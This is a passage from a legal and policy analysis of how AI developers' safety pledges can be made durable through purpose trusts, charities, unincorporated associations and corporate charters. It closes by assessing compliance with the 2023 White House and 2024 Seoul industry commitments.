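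The trust in *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) was much closer to a safety trust. The Astor family had put shares in *The Observer* newspaper in trust for aims that included good understanding between nations and the independence and integrity of newspapers. In a second settlement, they gave to charity whatever might come back to them if the first failed. The case note *Trusts of Imperfect Obligation* records that the second settlement's trustees and the Attorney General, acting for the charities, argued that the first had failed. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* explains that the judge agreed because the aims were too uncertain and no one could enforce the trust.

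The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952) called the lawsuit a "purely friendly action" to settle the trust's validity while its principal founder was alive. The magazine reported that the trustees' powers and the trust's continuity had survived, and that only the provision for distributing the profits had failed. Founders who doubt their trust's validity can likewise ask a court to rule early, instead of leaving the investors to test it in 2032.

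Suppose the five founders had put their shares into an English trust "for the safe development of AI", with no second settlement. The trust would probably be void, so the founders would own the shares again and could sell them to the investors. More precise drafting, such as a duty to vote against any removal of the audit clause, would fix the vagueness, but there would still be no one to enforce the trust. English courts have sometimes upheld a trust for a purpose that directly benefits identifiable people. In *Re Denley* (1969), the High Court upheld a trust that kept a sports ground mainly for a company's employees, because the employees could go to court to enforce it. A trust that protects humanity in general has no identifiable group that could do the same.

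### Charitable trusts

The beneficiary principle does not apply to charities because the state enforces them on the public's behalf. In England a trust qualifies as a charity only if all its purposes are charitable and it benefits the public. The statutory list of charitable purposes includes education and the saving of lives, so a trust that funds research into AI safety would probably qualify, but probably not if it also aimed to make the founders' company successful. In *Philippe and others v Cameron and others*, reported in Estates Gazette, a trust connected with a church tennis club failed because its terms allowed spending on any purpose connected with the church, including ones that might not be charitable.

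In England and the United States, an attorney general can sue trustees who misuse charitable property. England also has a specialised regulator, the Charity Commission, which can investigate a charity and in serious cases remove its trustees. Most American states leave oversight to the attorney general's office, so Tallarita's point about overstretched attorneys general also applies to charitable trusts.

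Private people have only limited standing. In both countries, a trustee can sue a fellow trustee for breach. In England, anyone else with a sufficient interest in a charity can start proceedings, but normally needs permission from the Charity Commission or a judge. American courts traditionally refused to hear donors' suits because the donors had given the property away. Many states have since relaxed this rule for the settlor, the person who created the trust. The Oregon Revised Statutes, for example, allow the settlor of a charitable trust to sue to enforce it. Someone who later gives money to an existing charity is in a weaker position, which matters in cases such as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI.

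American courts also allow suits by people with a "special interest", who stand to gain from the charity in a way the public does not. In 1985 New York's highest court let employees of certain companies challenge a foundation's plan to give away its assets, because the foundation's own documents named them as preferred recipients. A resident who fears an unsafe model has no comparable claim on a trust for AI safety. Founders who want a particular group to have standing should therefore name that group in the trust document.

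### Purpose trusts created by statute

Several legislatures have removed the main obstacle posed by the beneficiary principle by letting the trust document appoint someone to enforce a noncharitable purpose. Delaware did so by widening a part of its code that had dealt with cemeteries, as the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Amending Titles 10 and 12 of the Delaware Code* records. Under the current text of the resulting section 3556 of title 12, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a trust for any declared purpose "not impossible of attainment" is valid even if it has no identifiable beneficiary.

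The trust document can name an "enforcer", the person who enforces such a trust. If it doesn't, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Unless the document says otherwise, anyone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. An engineer who conducts the company's audits might qualify, for example.

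The document can also give one person "exclusive standing" to enforce the trust. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* added that rule in August 2025 for trusts regardless of when they were created, and made enforcers fiduciaries unless the document provides otherwise. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) presents exclusive standing as a way to give drafters certainty about who can sue. It is also a danger for a safety commitment, because a valid trust may never be enforced if the only person with standing is a friend of the company's chief executive.

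Other states restrict purpose trusts more. Many have adopted versions of section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that also allows purpose trusts with enforcers. But *Patagonia, Purpose Trusts, and Stewardship Trusts* (Groff and Gary, 2023) points out that a court may reduce the property in such a trust if the trust holds more than its purpose requires. A judge who thought two shares enough for the purpose might release the other 78. Some states also limit how long the trust can last. Oregon's version, in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, allows enforcement for no more than 90 years.

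The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2598* (2019) therefore created the stewardship trust, a separate form for owning businesses. *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* (Gary, 2025) describes people it might suit, such as a group who started a business with an environmental mission and may need to sell their shares to retire. The trust must have a trustee who owns the shares, a stewardship committee of at least three people, and at least one enforcer. Nobody may hold more than one of these roles. The committee normally tells the trustee how to vote, but the trustee must refuse an instruction that plainly contradicts the trust's terms or that she knows would be a serious breach of duty.

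### Changing or ending a trust

A trust document can reserve powers of amendment to the settlor, but reserving too many is risky. *Protecting Corporate Values* (Ho and Harding, 2025) warns that a court may find that settlors who keep control of how the trust distributes its property never really intended to create a trust. If a founder can still rewrite the trust's purpose years later, investors can also try to persuade them to do it. Founders can instead give the power to a protector, an outsider who may approve changes or dismiss trustees, but the protector will also need a successor.

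Under the English rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a trust's beneficiaries can end it by unanimously demanding the property, if they are all adults of sound mind and together own the whole benefit. A pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so it can't be ended this way. Ho and Harding conclude that careful drafting can make a trust's purposes "legally immutable", unlike a company's articles, which can always be changed.

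Oregon and Delaware law allow some purpose trusts to be changed after they are set up. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Stewardship trust* lets a stewardship trust be modified or ended if every committee member and every enforcer agrees, unless the trust document provides otherwise. Since 2025, a Delaware purpose trust without beneficiaries can also be changed through the state's out-of-court procedure, which by default requires the written consent or non-objection of every serving enforcer. Delaware trustees can also merge a trust with a new one to replace its administrative terms. Founders who want the purpose to be permanent have to exclude or restrict these options where the law lets them.

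A charity's purpose is easier to update. Under a doctrine called cy-près ("as near as possible"), a court can redirect the property to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or impracticable. In Oregon, the attorney general must be a party to any case that modifies or ends a charitable trust. English law also allows redirection when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property, and the Charity Commission can approve many such changes itself.

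American courts have sometimes been stricter. Beryl Buck left oil shares for charitable work in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco, and their value rose enormously after her death. The foundation that distributed the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties. In 1986 a California judge refused, ruling that a purpose does not become impracticable merely because the money would do more good elsewhere. Managers who say in 2032 that the audit budget would buy more safety if spent another way would be making much the same argument as the foundation. Cy-près traditionally covers only charities, so a purpose trust's document should say who may approve a replacement for an obsolete audit.

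| | English charitable trust | Delaware purpose trust | Oregon stewardship trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | The Attorney General, the Charity Commission, the trustees, and interested people with permission | The enforcer, whom the document or the court appoints | One or more enforcers, whom the document or the court appoints |
| Who can change the purpose | A court or the Charity Commission, within the limits of cy-près | A court in some cases, or by default an agreement that includes every enforcer | By default, the whole committee and all the enforcers together |
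| Time limit | None | None for property such as shares | None in the section that creates it |

### Patagonia's trust

The best-known recent purpose trust owns the voting shares of Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family had controlled the whole company. In a letter that Patagonia published, Chouinard wrote that he rejected a stock-market listing because even well-meaning public companies face too much pressure for short-term gain. The company had discussed a trust about 15 years earlier, according to an interview with its director of philosophy cited in *Set It in Stone* (Lu, 2024). At that time, however, a trust had to benefit human beings.

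In September 2022 the family transferred all of Patagonia's voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust (Patagonia, *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is "going purpose"*, 2022). The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. Patagonia expected to pay it about $100 million a year. The trust approves important decisions such as board appointments and changes to the company's charter, according to Fortune (2022).

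The division gives the votes to people who don't receive the profits. A buyer might offer a billion dollars for Patagonia, but the trustees could not keep the money, and the nonprofit that would gain most has no vote on the sale. An AI developer could copy this only in part. The Chouinards controlled all the shares and so could give them all away, but the founders in the running example have already sold 62% of the votes to investors.

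Patagonia's statement says the trust will help ensure there is "never deviation from the intent of the founder", but outsiders cannot see who could enforce that. Lu found that neither the full list of trustees nor the rules for replacing them were public, and that the interview did not name the state whose law governs the trust. Ho and Harding write that Patagonia adopted Oregon's form, but Groff and Gary say only that Oregon calls this type of trust a stewardship trust. If Patagonia's trust is an Oregon stewardship trust, it must have an independent enforcer, but other states' laws may require less.

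The structure also hasn't been tested without the Chouinard family, who at the time of the transfer sat on Patagonia's board and guided the trust that elects it. The company's good behaviour since 2022 may therefore owe more to the family than to the trust. Better evidence will come after they have left, especially if a year of heavy losses makes it expensive for the company to keep to its principles.

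### What the founders could put into trust

Suppose the founders in the running example create a Delaware purpose trust in 2027. They have several kinds of property to choose from.

The founders' 80 voting shares are the obvious ones to put in a trust, but they matter only if removing the audit clause takes a two-thirds majority. In that case, founders who kept the shares personally might sell them to the investors, who would then have more than enough votes to remove the clause. A trust can forbid that sale, but the investors could still buy the votes they lack from employees. The trust would need 334 shares to block the removal on its own.

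The special share would do much more, because the trustees could then veto the removal of the audit clause. They could also veto mergers and sales of the models if the certificate covers those.

The founders could add $20 million to pay for the audits, so that the company cannot claim that it lacks the money. The trustees would still need a contract with the company that gives them the right to enter its offices and inspect its models. The trust can hold that contract as well.

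If the company skips the audit in 2032, in breach of the certificate, the trustees can seek an injunction as stockholders and can also sue on their contract. If the company first asks for their consent, the trustees must follow the trust document rather than their own opinion of the audit. The document might allow consent only when an independent expert certifies that another test is at least as strict.

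If the trustees consent improperly, the enforcer can ask the Court of Chancery to stop or replace them. The enforcer's claim is ordinarily against the trustees, so if they refuse to sue the company, the enforcer must first act against them, and a training run might finish in the meantime. The founders can shorten the delay by requiring the company and the trustees to give the enforcer 60 days' notice of any proposed consent. The founders, as former settlors, have no automatic right to sue, but the trust document can give them one. The company's users and neighbours have no right to sue unless their interest in the trust's purpose is greater than the public's. Even then, the statute by default lets them ask only for an enforcer to be appointed or removed.

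### Trustees without masters and enforcers without money

Critics worry that the trustees answer to nobody. Investors in an ordinary company can vote out a bad board, but when a trust has no beneficiaries, there is no one to vote out its trustees. Lu warns that misaligned trustees could do catastrophic damage because trusts are designed to be hard to dissolve. He also describes "trustee capture", in which trustees yield to the managers and employees they are supposed to supervise.

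Ho and Harding note that shareholders generally owe no fiduciary duty when they vote to amend a company's constitution, while a trustee who casts the same vote must serve the purpose of the trust. The strength of that duty depends on how the trust document is drafted. According to Morris Nichols, if a Delaware trust document sets no limits on a trustee's discretion, a court should intervene only over dishonesty or an improper motive, and should not review whether the decision was reasonable. Trustees with only a general duty to promote safe AI could therefore probably agree to drop the audit, but trustees with an express duty to refuse could not.

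Lu proposes guarding against capture by having several trustees, choosing them from the groups the company affects, and planning their succession carefully. These measures would help against a single weak trustee, but they would help less if the company's staff threatened to leave together, since the trustees might win the dispute and be left with a company that has no staff.

The enforcer is a weaker safeguard than the statutes suggest. She gains nothing personally by winning, and a lawsuit against a wealthy company's allies could cost millions. According to a description of the roles from the Oregon Legislature, she acts "in the rare event of a dispute" and can request information and receive grievances. An enforcer who has heard nothing for five years may not be ready to go to court in a week. Worse, the Oregon committee she watches can by default remove her without giving a reason.

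Founders can fix most of this in the trust document. They can bar the committee from dismissing the enforcer, pay her a salary, and set aside a legal fund that the trustees do not control. Delaware's 2025 amendments also extended the rules on awards of legal fees to enforcers, although an award comes only after the expense has been incurred. It is harder to ensure that the enforcer will want to act. An organisation that already campaigns for AI safety would have more reason to do so than a retired friend of the founders, provided it does not depend on the company for donations.

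## Who is bound when a group without legal form makes the pledge?

When several companies publish a joint pledge, they often don't register a company or set up a trust. They may give the group a name, a website and a steering committee without creating a legal entity separate from the signatories. Under English law, the group is an unincorporated association if its members have agreed on rules for a common purpose. Otherwise, there may be no group in law.

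### When a group counts as an association

The leading English definition comes from a tax dispute. The Inland Revenue wanted to charge the Conservative Party's central office corporation tax, which applied to companies and unincorporated associations. In the Court of Appeal's *Conservative and Unionist Central Office v Burrell* (1981), Lord Justice Lawton described an unincorporated association as two or more people who

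- have joined together for a common purpose other than business
- owe each other duties under mutual undertakings
- have rules that settle who controls the organisation and its funds, and on what terms
- can join or leave at will.

Lawton added that a contract must bind the members to one another, and the party had no such contract. Nobody could join the party directly. Members of the public joined a local constituency association, while MPs belonged to the parliamentary party, and no contract connected the two. The Revenue argued that the party's Leader linked them, but nobody could identify who had made the rules for electing the Leader, or who could change them. Lawton also found no point at which the supposed association had begun. The party therefore failed the test, even though it had centuries of history, a headquarters and its own funds.

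A joint pledge has a starting date, but its text may not set out how another company joins, who can change the wording or who decides whether a signatory has complied. The Revenue lost its case because of similar gaps.

A group of businesses can be an unincorporated association despite the words "other than business". In *Keene v Wellcom London Ltd* (2014), Mr Justice Peter Smith treated a federation of employers in the printing trade as one. Companies that joined together to make a profit would more likely have formed a partnership.

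### A contract among the members

An English unincorporated association is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or make a contract. The High Court case *Hunt & Anor v McLaren & Ors* (2006) concerned a Horley football club whose ground had sold for almost £4 million. The club could own neither the ground nor the money, so trustees held them. In *Barnett v Walker & Ors*, the claimant named an association as a defendant but had to accept that he could not sue it in its own name. Local Government Lawyer notes that only a statute can give such a group separate recognition, as Parliament has done for trade unions.

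In *Neville Estates v Madden* (1962), Mr Justice Cross distinguished three ways to treat a gift to an association. The members may take it as co-owners, each free to withdraw a share. They may instead take it subject to their contract with each other, so that nobody can withdraw a share alone. Or the donor may have tried to create a trust for the association's purposes, which fails unless the association is a charity. *Re Recher's Will Trusts* (1972) developed the second approach, treating the association's rules as a contract among the members that determines how the officers may spend the money.

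In English law, then, a "pledge by the association" to audit every large model can only be a pledge by the members to each other, and they can release each other from it. In *Recher*, Mr Justice Brightman wrote that all the members could agree to end their contract and share out the assets: "No one would have any locus standi [legal standing] to stop them so doing." Mr Justice Lewison relied on this passage in *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney-General* (2008).

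A steering committee may sign contracts with outsiders, but it cannot make the association a party to them. If it hires an auditor, the contract is ordinarily with the committee members who authorised it, and the auditor can sue them personally. Later committee members do not automatically replace them as parties to the contract.

### How a newcomer becomes bound

In *Evangelou v McNicol* (2016), five new Labour Party members went to the High Court to challenge a decision to exclude people who had been members for less than six months from a leadership election. Summarising the law, Mr Justice Hickinbottom said that people who join an association accept its rules, if they are accessible, whether or not they have read them. Courts treat the rules as generally complete and do not readily add unwritten terms.

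Hickinbottom ruled for the recruits, but four days later the Court of Appeal ruled against them in *Christine Evangelou and others v Iain McNicol* (2016). Both courts treated the rule book as a contract between the members. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2016), the appeal judges found that the wording clearly allowed the party's executive committee to decide who could vote. The recruits had joined on terms that let the committee exclude them.

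A company joining a safety pledge should therefore check what the pledge's steering committee may do. If the committee can redefine "large model", the company also accepts later definitions, within the limits of that power. To be bound, the company must also join, usually by applying and being admitted. A chief executive's statement of support at a conference does not make her company a member. If the pledge has no admission procedure, every existing member must probably agree to admit the company under ordinary contract principles.

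### What a leaver still owes

Leaving such a group is easier. *Finch v Oake* (1896) concerned a society that gave traders legal help in return for an annual subscription. The Court of Appeal held that a member could resign at any time without the other members' consent, and that his membership ended as soon as the society received his letter. He could not then withdraw his resignation, and had to be elected again to rejoin.

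A member may resign without writing a letter. In *Re Sick and Funeral Society of St John's Sunday School Golcar* (1972), Mr Justice Megarry held that conduct is enough if it adequately conveys the decision to leave. A developer that stops paying its dues and attending meetings may therefore have left the pledge, although a few missed meetings would be weak evidence of that.

A company that leaves remains liable for what it already owed, including unpaid subscriptions and damages for breaches while it was a member. Whether it owes anything more depends on the group's rules. The traders in *Finch* had no obligation beyond their subscriptions, so the court did not have to decide how resignation affects a longer commitment. A pledge could require a year's notice, or an audit of any model that a company began training before it left. An English court would probably enforce a clear and reasonable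 term of that kind. Without one, a company could apparently resign and begin an unaudited training run the next day.

### Changing the rules without everyone's consent

In *Harington v Sendall* (1903), a club raised its annual subscription by majority vote, although its rules did not provide for amending them. Mr Justice Joyce held that the increase did not bind a member who objected. The members had made a contract, and a majority can change a contract for everyone only if its terms allow it. Drafters sometimes leave out a power to amend, as they did in the rules of the ex-servicemen's club in *Abbatt v Treasury Solicitor*.

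Silence in the text therefore gives each signatory a veto, but the pledge is less durable than it looks because signatories are free to leave. If seven of eight companies want to drop the audit and one refuses, the seven can resign and sign a new text without it, leaving the eighth with no other company to hold to the original.

If the rules contain a procedure, the majority must follow it. In *Edwards and another v Halliwell and others* (1950), a trade union increased its members' contributions without the ballot its rules required. Members of its Cricklewood branch sued, and the court declared the increase invalid.

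Even a properly conducted vote may not bind every member. In *Hole v Garnsey* (1930), a majority in a registered farmers' society amended the rules to make members subscribe for more shares. The House of Lords held that the amendment did not bind a member who dissented, because a general power to amend the rules does not justify every alteration. By analogy, a majority of signatories could probably adjust the threshold for an audit, but a vote requiring each company to hand its model weights to a common laboratory would be much easier to challenge.

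### Who controls the money

A member who leaves an association normally loses any interest in its funds, and a new member gains one, subject to the association's rules.

*Unincorporated Associations and Their Dissolution* (2009), a case note, describes *Re Bucks Constabulary Fund (No 2)* (1979), in which the members of a fund for police widows and orphans dissolved it after their force merged into a larger one. The fund had no rule on who should receive the surplus, and Mr Justice Walton held that those who were members when it was dissolved should share it equally.

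The printers' federation in *Keene* is a closer model for a pledge among companies. Most members had resigned or been expelled by 1987, when the management committee stopped meeting. No one had paid a subscription since 1986, but the federation still had investments worth about £590,000. Its trustees asked the court to declare that it had already dissolved and to give the money to a printing charity.

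The judge refused both requests. He wrote of the federation, "Whilst it sleeps it is not dead". He then dissolved it himself and divided the assets among the surviving members in proportion to their contributions, as its rules provided. Companies that had ceased to exist before the order received nothing, because membership was personal to them. He treated one company as having succeeded to another's membership because it had taken over that company's shares in what he regarded as an amalgamation or reconstruction.

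*Hanchett-Stamford* concerned an association with one surviving member. The Performing and Captive Animals Defence League had about 250 members in 1962, but by 2006 only a married couple remained. It owned a house worth £675,000 and investments worth £1.77 million. When the husband died, the association ended, because one person cannot have a contract with herself. Walton had suggested in *Bucks* that a sole survivor would get nothing and the assets would pass to the Crown as ownerless property. Lewison disagreed. The couple could have divided the assets the day before the husband died, and Lewison saw no reason why the death should deprive the widow of her share. She became entitled to everything, free of the League's rules. She wanted to give it all to an animal charity, but had no legal duty to do so.

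A joint audit fund held on these terms could likewise become the unrestricted property of the last remaining company in the group. To keep the money available for audits, the founders need a valid trust or a company with suitable restrictions.

In *Burrell*, Brightman, by then an appeal judge, considered money given to a group that fails Lawton's test. He suggested that a donor to the Conservatives' central funds had given the treasurers a mandate, meaning an instruction to spend the money on the party's purposes, and could ask a court to stop them misusing it. But he warned that a donor might have difficulty once the treasurer changed, because perhaps only the original treasurer could be sued for what his successors did.

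### Who can sue

Any member can sue on the contract, even if the association is not a legal person. If one signatory prepares to train a model without the promised audit, another can ask for an injunction. The member who sues might well be a competitor that has paid for its own audits and does not want its rival to avoid the expense. That gives it a stronger motive to enforce the pledge than most public officials or appointed enforcers have. But competitors can also agree to tolerate each other's breaches, and if the contract restricts competition too much, competition law may make parts of it unenforceable.

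A dispute with the group as a whole is harder to bring to court because suing every member separately may be impractical. The English civil procedure rules therefore allow one person to represent others who have the same interest in the claim. In *Evangelou* the recruits sued the party's general secretary as the representative of all members except themselves. In a representative claim, the judgment normally binds everyone represented, but enforcing it against someone who is not a party to the claim requires the court's permission. If the signatories are divided over the audit, there may be no single company that can represent them all.

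Damages against the group are even harder to obtain. *Notes of Cases*, a case note on trade-union expulsions, explains that members are not liable if a committee breaks the rules without their authority. If the committee had their authority, older cases treated it as the agent of every member, including the one who was suing.

Drafters can avoid some of these problems by making each company owe the audit duty directly to every other member. Otherwise a court may treat a breach as a wrong to the association, which one member cannot always pursue if the majority prefers not to.

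### How American statutes differ

Several American statutes give these groups some or all of the legal personality that English law withholds.

The Revised Uniform Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act (2008), a model statute that some states have enacted, covers two or more members who join under an agreement for a common nonprofit purpose. The agreement can be oral or implied from conduct. The Act makes the association a legal entity separate from its members, and the association exists perpetually unless its governing principles provide otherwise. It can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Members do not become liable for its debts merely by belonging to it.

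Under that act, an association that hired an auditor would itself be the auditor's client, and would remain so even if every original member left. It could also sue a member that broke an enforceable promise to it. If the governing principles do not deal with resignation, members can resign at any time, but they normally remain bound by obligations they incurred and commitments they made before leaving. Those commitments might include a promise to audit future models, but a court would have to decide whether that promise is such a commitment or simply a condition of membership.

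The act also changes the default rule on amendments, so that a majority of the votes cast at a members' meeting can amend the governing principles unless those principles set another rule. If a pledge has no amendment rule, one dissenting company in England could block the removal of the audit, but in a state with the revised act the other members could outvote it.

Delaware has an earlier version of the uniform act, in chapter 19 of title 6 of its code. The Delaware statute lets a nonprofit association hold property in its own name and treats the association as separate from its members for contract and tort claims. It contains little about internal matters such as admission and amendment, which are largely left to the members' agreement.

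California's Corporations Code defines an unincorporated association more widely, as two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether for profit or not. The association can own property and can sue and be sued in its own name. If its governing principles provide no amendment procedure, the members can amend its governing documents by vote.

All three statutes still require an agreement or mutual consent to form a group, so a list of signatures does not necessarily create an association. The statutes also do not make a loosely worded promise binding.

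### Did the signatories mean to make a contract?

Companies that make the same promise to each other avoid the main obstacle to enforcing a pledge to the public, because each company gives its promise in exchange for the others'. It is harder to establish whether they intended their promises to have legal consequences. English courts judge this by what the parties said and did. In business dealings, the courts presume that the parties intended legal consequences, and a party who denies this has a heavy burden of proof.

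Parties who sign the same text can become bound to each other by doing so, as *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897) shows. Two yacht owners entered a regatta by separately agreeing with the organising club to follow its rules. One yacht, the *Satanita*, hit and sank the other, the *Valkyrie*. The House of Lords held that the owners had also made a contract with each other by entering on those terms. The owner at fault therefore had to pay the full damages required by the rules and could not rely on a lower statutory limit.

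But parties can agree that their promises will not be legally binding. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), an American paper dealer and two English manufacturers recorded an arrangement to which they would "honourably pledge themselves" while excluding the jurisdiction of the courts. The House of Lords upheld that exclusion but enforced the individual orders that the manufacturers had accepted, because each was a separate contract. The label "voluntary commitments", which AI developers used for their joint pledge in 2023, also suggests that they did not intend to be legally bound, though less explicitly.

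The wording of a pledge can also affect whether it is binding. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* (1989), a parent company told a bank that it was its "policy" to ensure that a subsidiary could meet its debts. When the subsidiary collapsed, the parent refused to pay. The Court of Appeal held that the parent had accurately described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it. A developer that signs a text saying "our policy is to commission outside audits" could make the same argument.

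American law has a slightly different starting point. Under section 21 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, parties can form a contract without intending to be legally bound, but a clear indication that they do not intend to be bound may prevent a contract from forming.

A shared statement with no rules, funds or officers is weak because the signatories may not have intended a contract, and English law recognises no association without one. In that case, the companies have only made separate public statements with the same wording. Companies that want more can write a joint text as an enforceable agreement, as clothing brands did after a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013.

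### Seven signatories, three departures and four arrivals

Suppose seven AI developers sign the same pledge in 2027 not to train a model past a stated threshold without an outside audit. By 2032, three have left and four others have joined, so the group has eight members.

If the text is only a shared statement, none of the eleven companies owes the others anything under it. The departures and arrivals change the list of names on the website but not what the companies owe each other. Each company may still face consequences for misleading the public about its own conduct, but the other signatories cannot demand an audit.

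Now suppose the text is a binding contract under English law. Companies must give six months' notice to leave and need a two-thirds majority to amend it, and each company pays £1 million into a common audit fund when it joins.

The four original companies that stayed owe the audit to each other and to the four newcomers. The newcomers owe it to all the other current members from the day they joined, on the terms then in force. The newcomers are not responsible for breaches by others in 2029, and they probably cannot sue over a breach that was complete before anyone made them a promise.

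The three members who left had to keep the promise until their six months' notice expired. If one of them trained a model without an audit during that time, the remaining members can still sue. After the notice period, the three can train models without an audit, and they can no longer insist that anyone else commission one. A resident of a city that the models endanger was never a party to the contract and has no claim under it at any stage.

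The two-thirds rule now requires six of eight votes, so the four newcomers can abolish the audit with the support of only two original signatories. If they do, nobody will have broken the pledge, but five of the seven companies that made it will have left or been outvoted.

If nobody has spent any of the money, the fund contains £11 million. If the eight remaining members dissolved the group and its rules didn't cover the surplus, each would receive £1.375 million and the three former members would get nothing. If seven members resigned instead, the eighth would own the whole £11 million, so a company that expects the group to collapse has a financial reason to be the last to leave.

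A signatory remains a member when its directors or shareholders change, but a firm that buys only the signatory's models and computers does not become a member.

If the five founders in the running example signed the 2027 pledge only in their own names, they made at most a contract with each other. Their company would not be a party, so its managers in 2032 could ignore the pledge. The founders could no longer carry it out because they have left the company.

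### The three forms compared

The table compares a Delaware corporation whose certificate of incorporation contains the pledge, a noncharitable purpose trust under Delaware law, and an English unincorporated association whose rules are a binding contract.

| | Corporation | Purpose trust | Unincorporated association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The company | The trustees, in how they use the trust property | The current members |
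| Who is the holder? | The stockholders, and the holder of any special share | The enforcer | Each current member |
| Who is the enforcer? | A stockholder, or the attorney general if the company exceeds its powers | The enforcer, whom the document or the court appoints | Any member, alone or as a representative of others |
| Who has the power to amend? | The board and a majority of the voting shares, plus any protected class | A court in some cases, or by default an agreement that includes every enforcer | Whoever the rules name, or otherwise all the members together |
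| What happens when the people change? | The company stays bound, but new directors and stockholders can amend the certificate | New trustees take the property on the same terms | Newcomers accept the current rules, leavers are mostly free, and the association ends if fewer than two members remain |

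## What has become of the AI developers' joint pledges?

AI developers have made four main joint pledges since 2023. None of their published terms specify how a company leaves, who can change the text or who decides whether a signatory has complied. A court would therefore struggle to find that any of the pledges created an association, and their wording makes a contract unlikely too.

### The White House commitments of 2023

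In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on a three-page list of eight commitments. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

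Wang and colleagues report that the companies said they intended to follow the list of "voluntary" commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. An intention is weaker than a promise, and the end date is unclear. California law already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company might argue that part of its pledge has expired, and the companies gave nobody the job of deciding whether it has.

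The White House came closest to being the holder of the pledges, but it had no legal right to make the companies keep them. It said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". It changed the terms for companies that joined later. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders had promised little about its own next model. The September text covered any model more powerful than the best one the signatory had produced.

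### How far the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators word for word from the commitments. They scored each company only on what it had published by the end of 2024, not on leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

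OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The median was 50%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Because both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Some of the September signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights had little to do with their work. The individual scores also support this explanation. Six of the first seven companies are large or well-funded frontier developers, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average, so signing early seems to have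 made little difference in itself.

Companies scored lower on rewarding outsiders who report flaws than in any other area except the security of model weights. The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

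The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images, so they had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

Companies earned points in this study for publishing suitable evidence, so a point may not mean much. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A missing point is equally hard to interpret, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway.

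### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, with 16 companies. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to develop their most capable models responsibly, "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", although lawyers often use "undertake" for binding promises.

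The central promise is stronger than anything in the White House list. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below them. But the company itself chooses the thresholds and assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

Each company can amend its approach alone. The signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publish the changes and the reasons for them. They also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved in checking compliance, "if at all", so a company could meet that commitment by saying that none are.

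The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and that promise is easy to check. Four more companies had joined by then or soon after, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records an addition to the list in February. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the twelve.

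| | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, for a total of eight among the twenty companies, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. The companies had agreed on no consequence for missing the deadline, and the two governments had no power to impose one.

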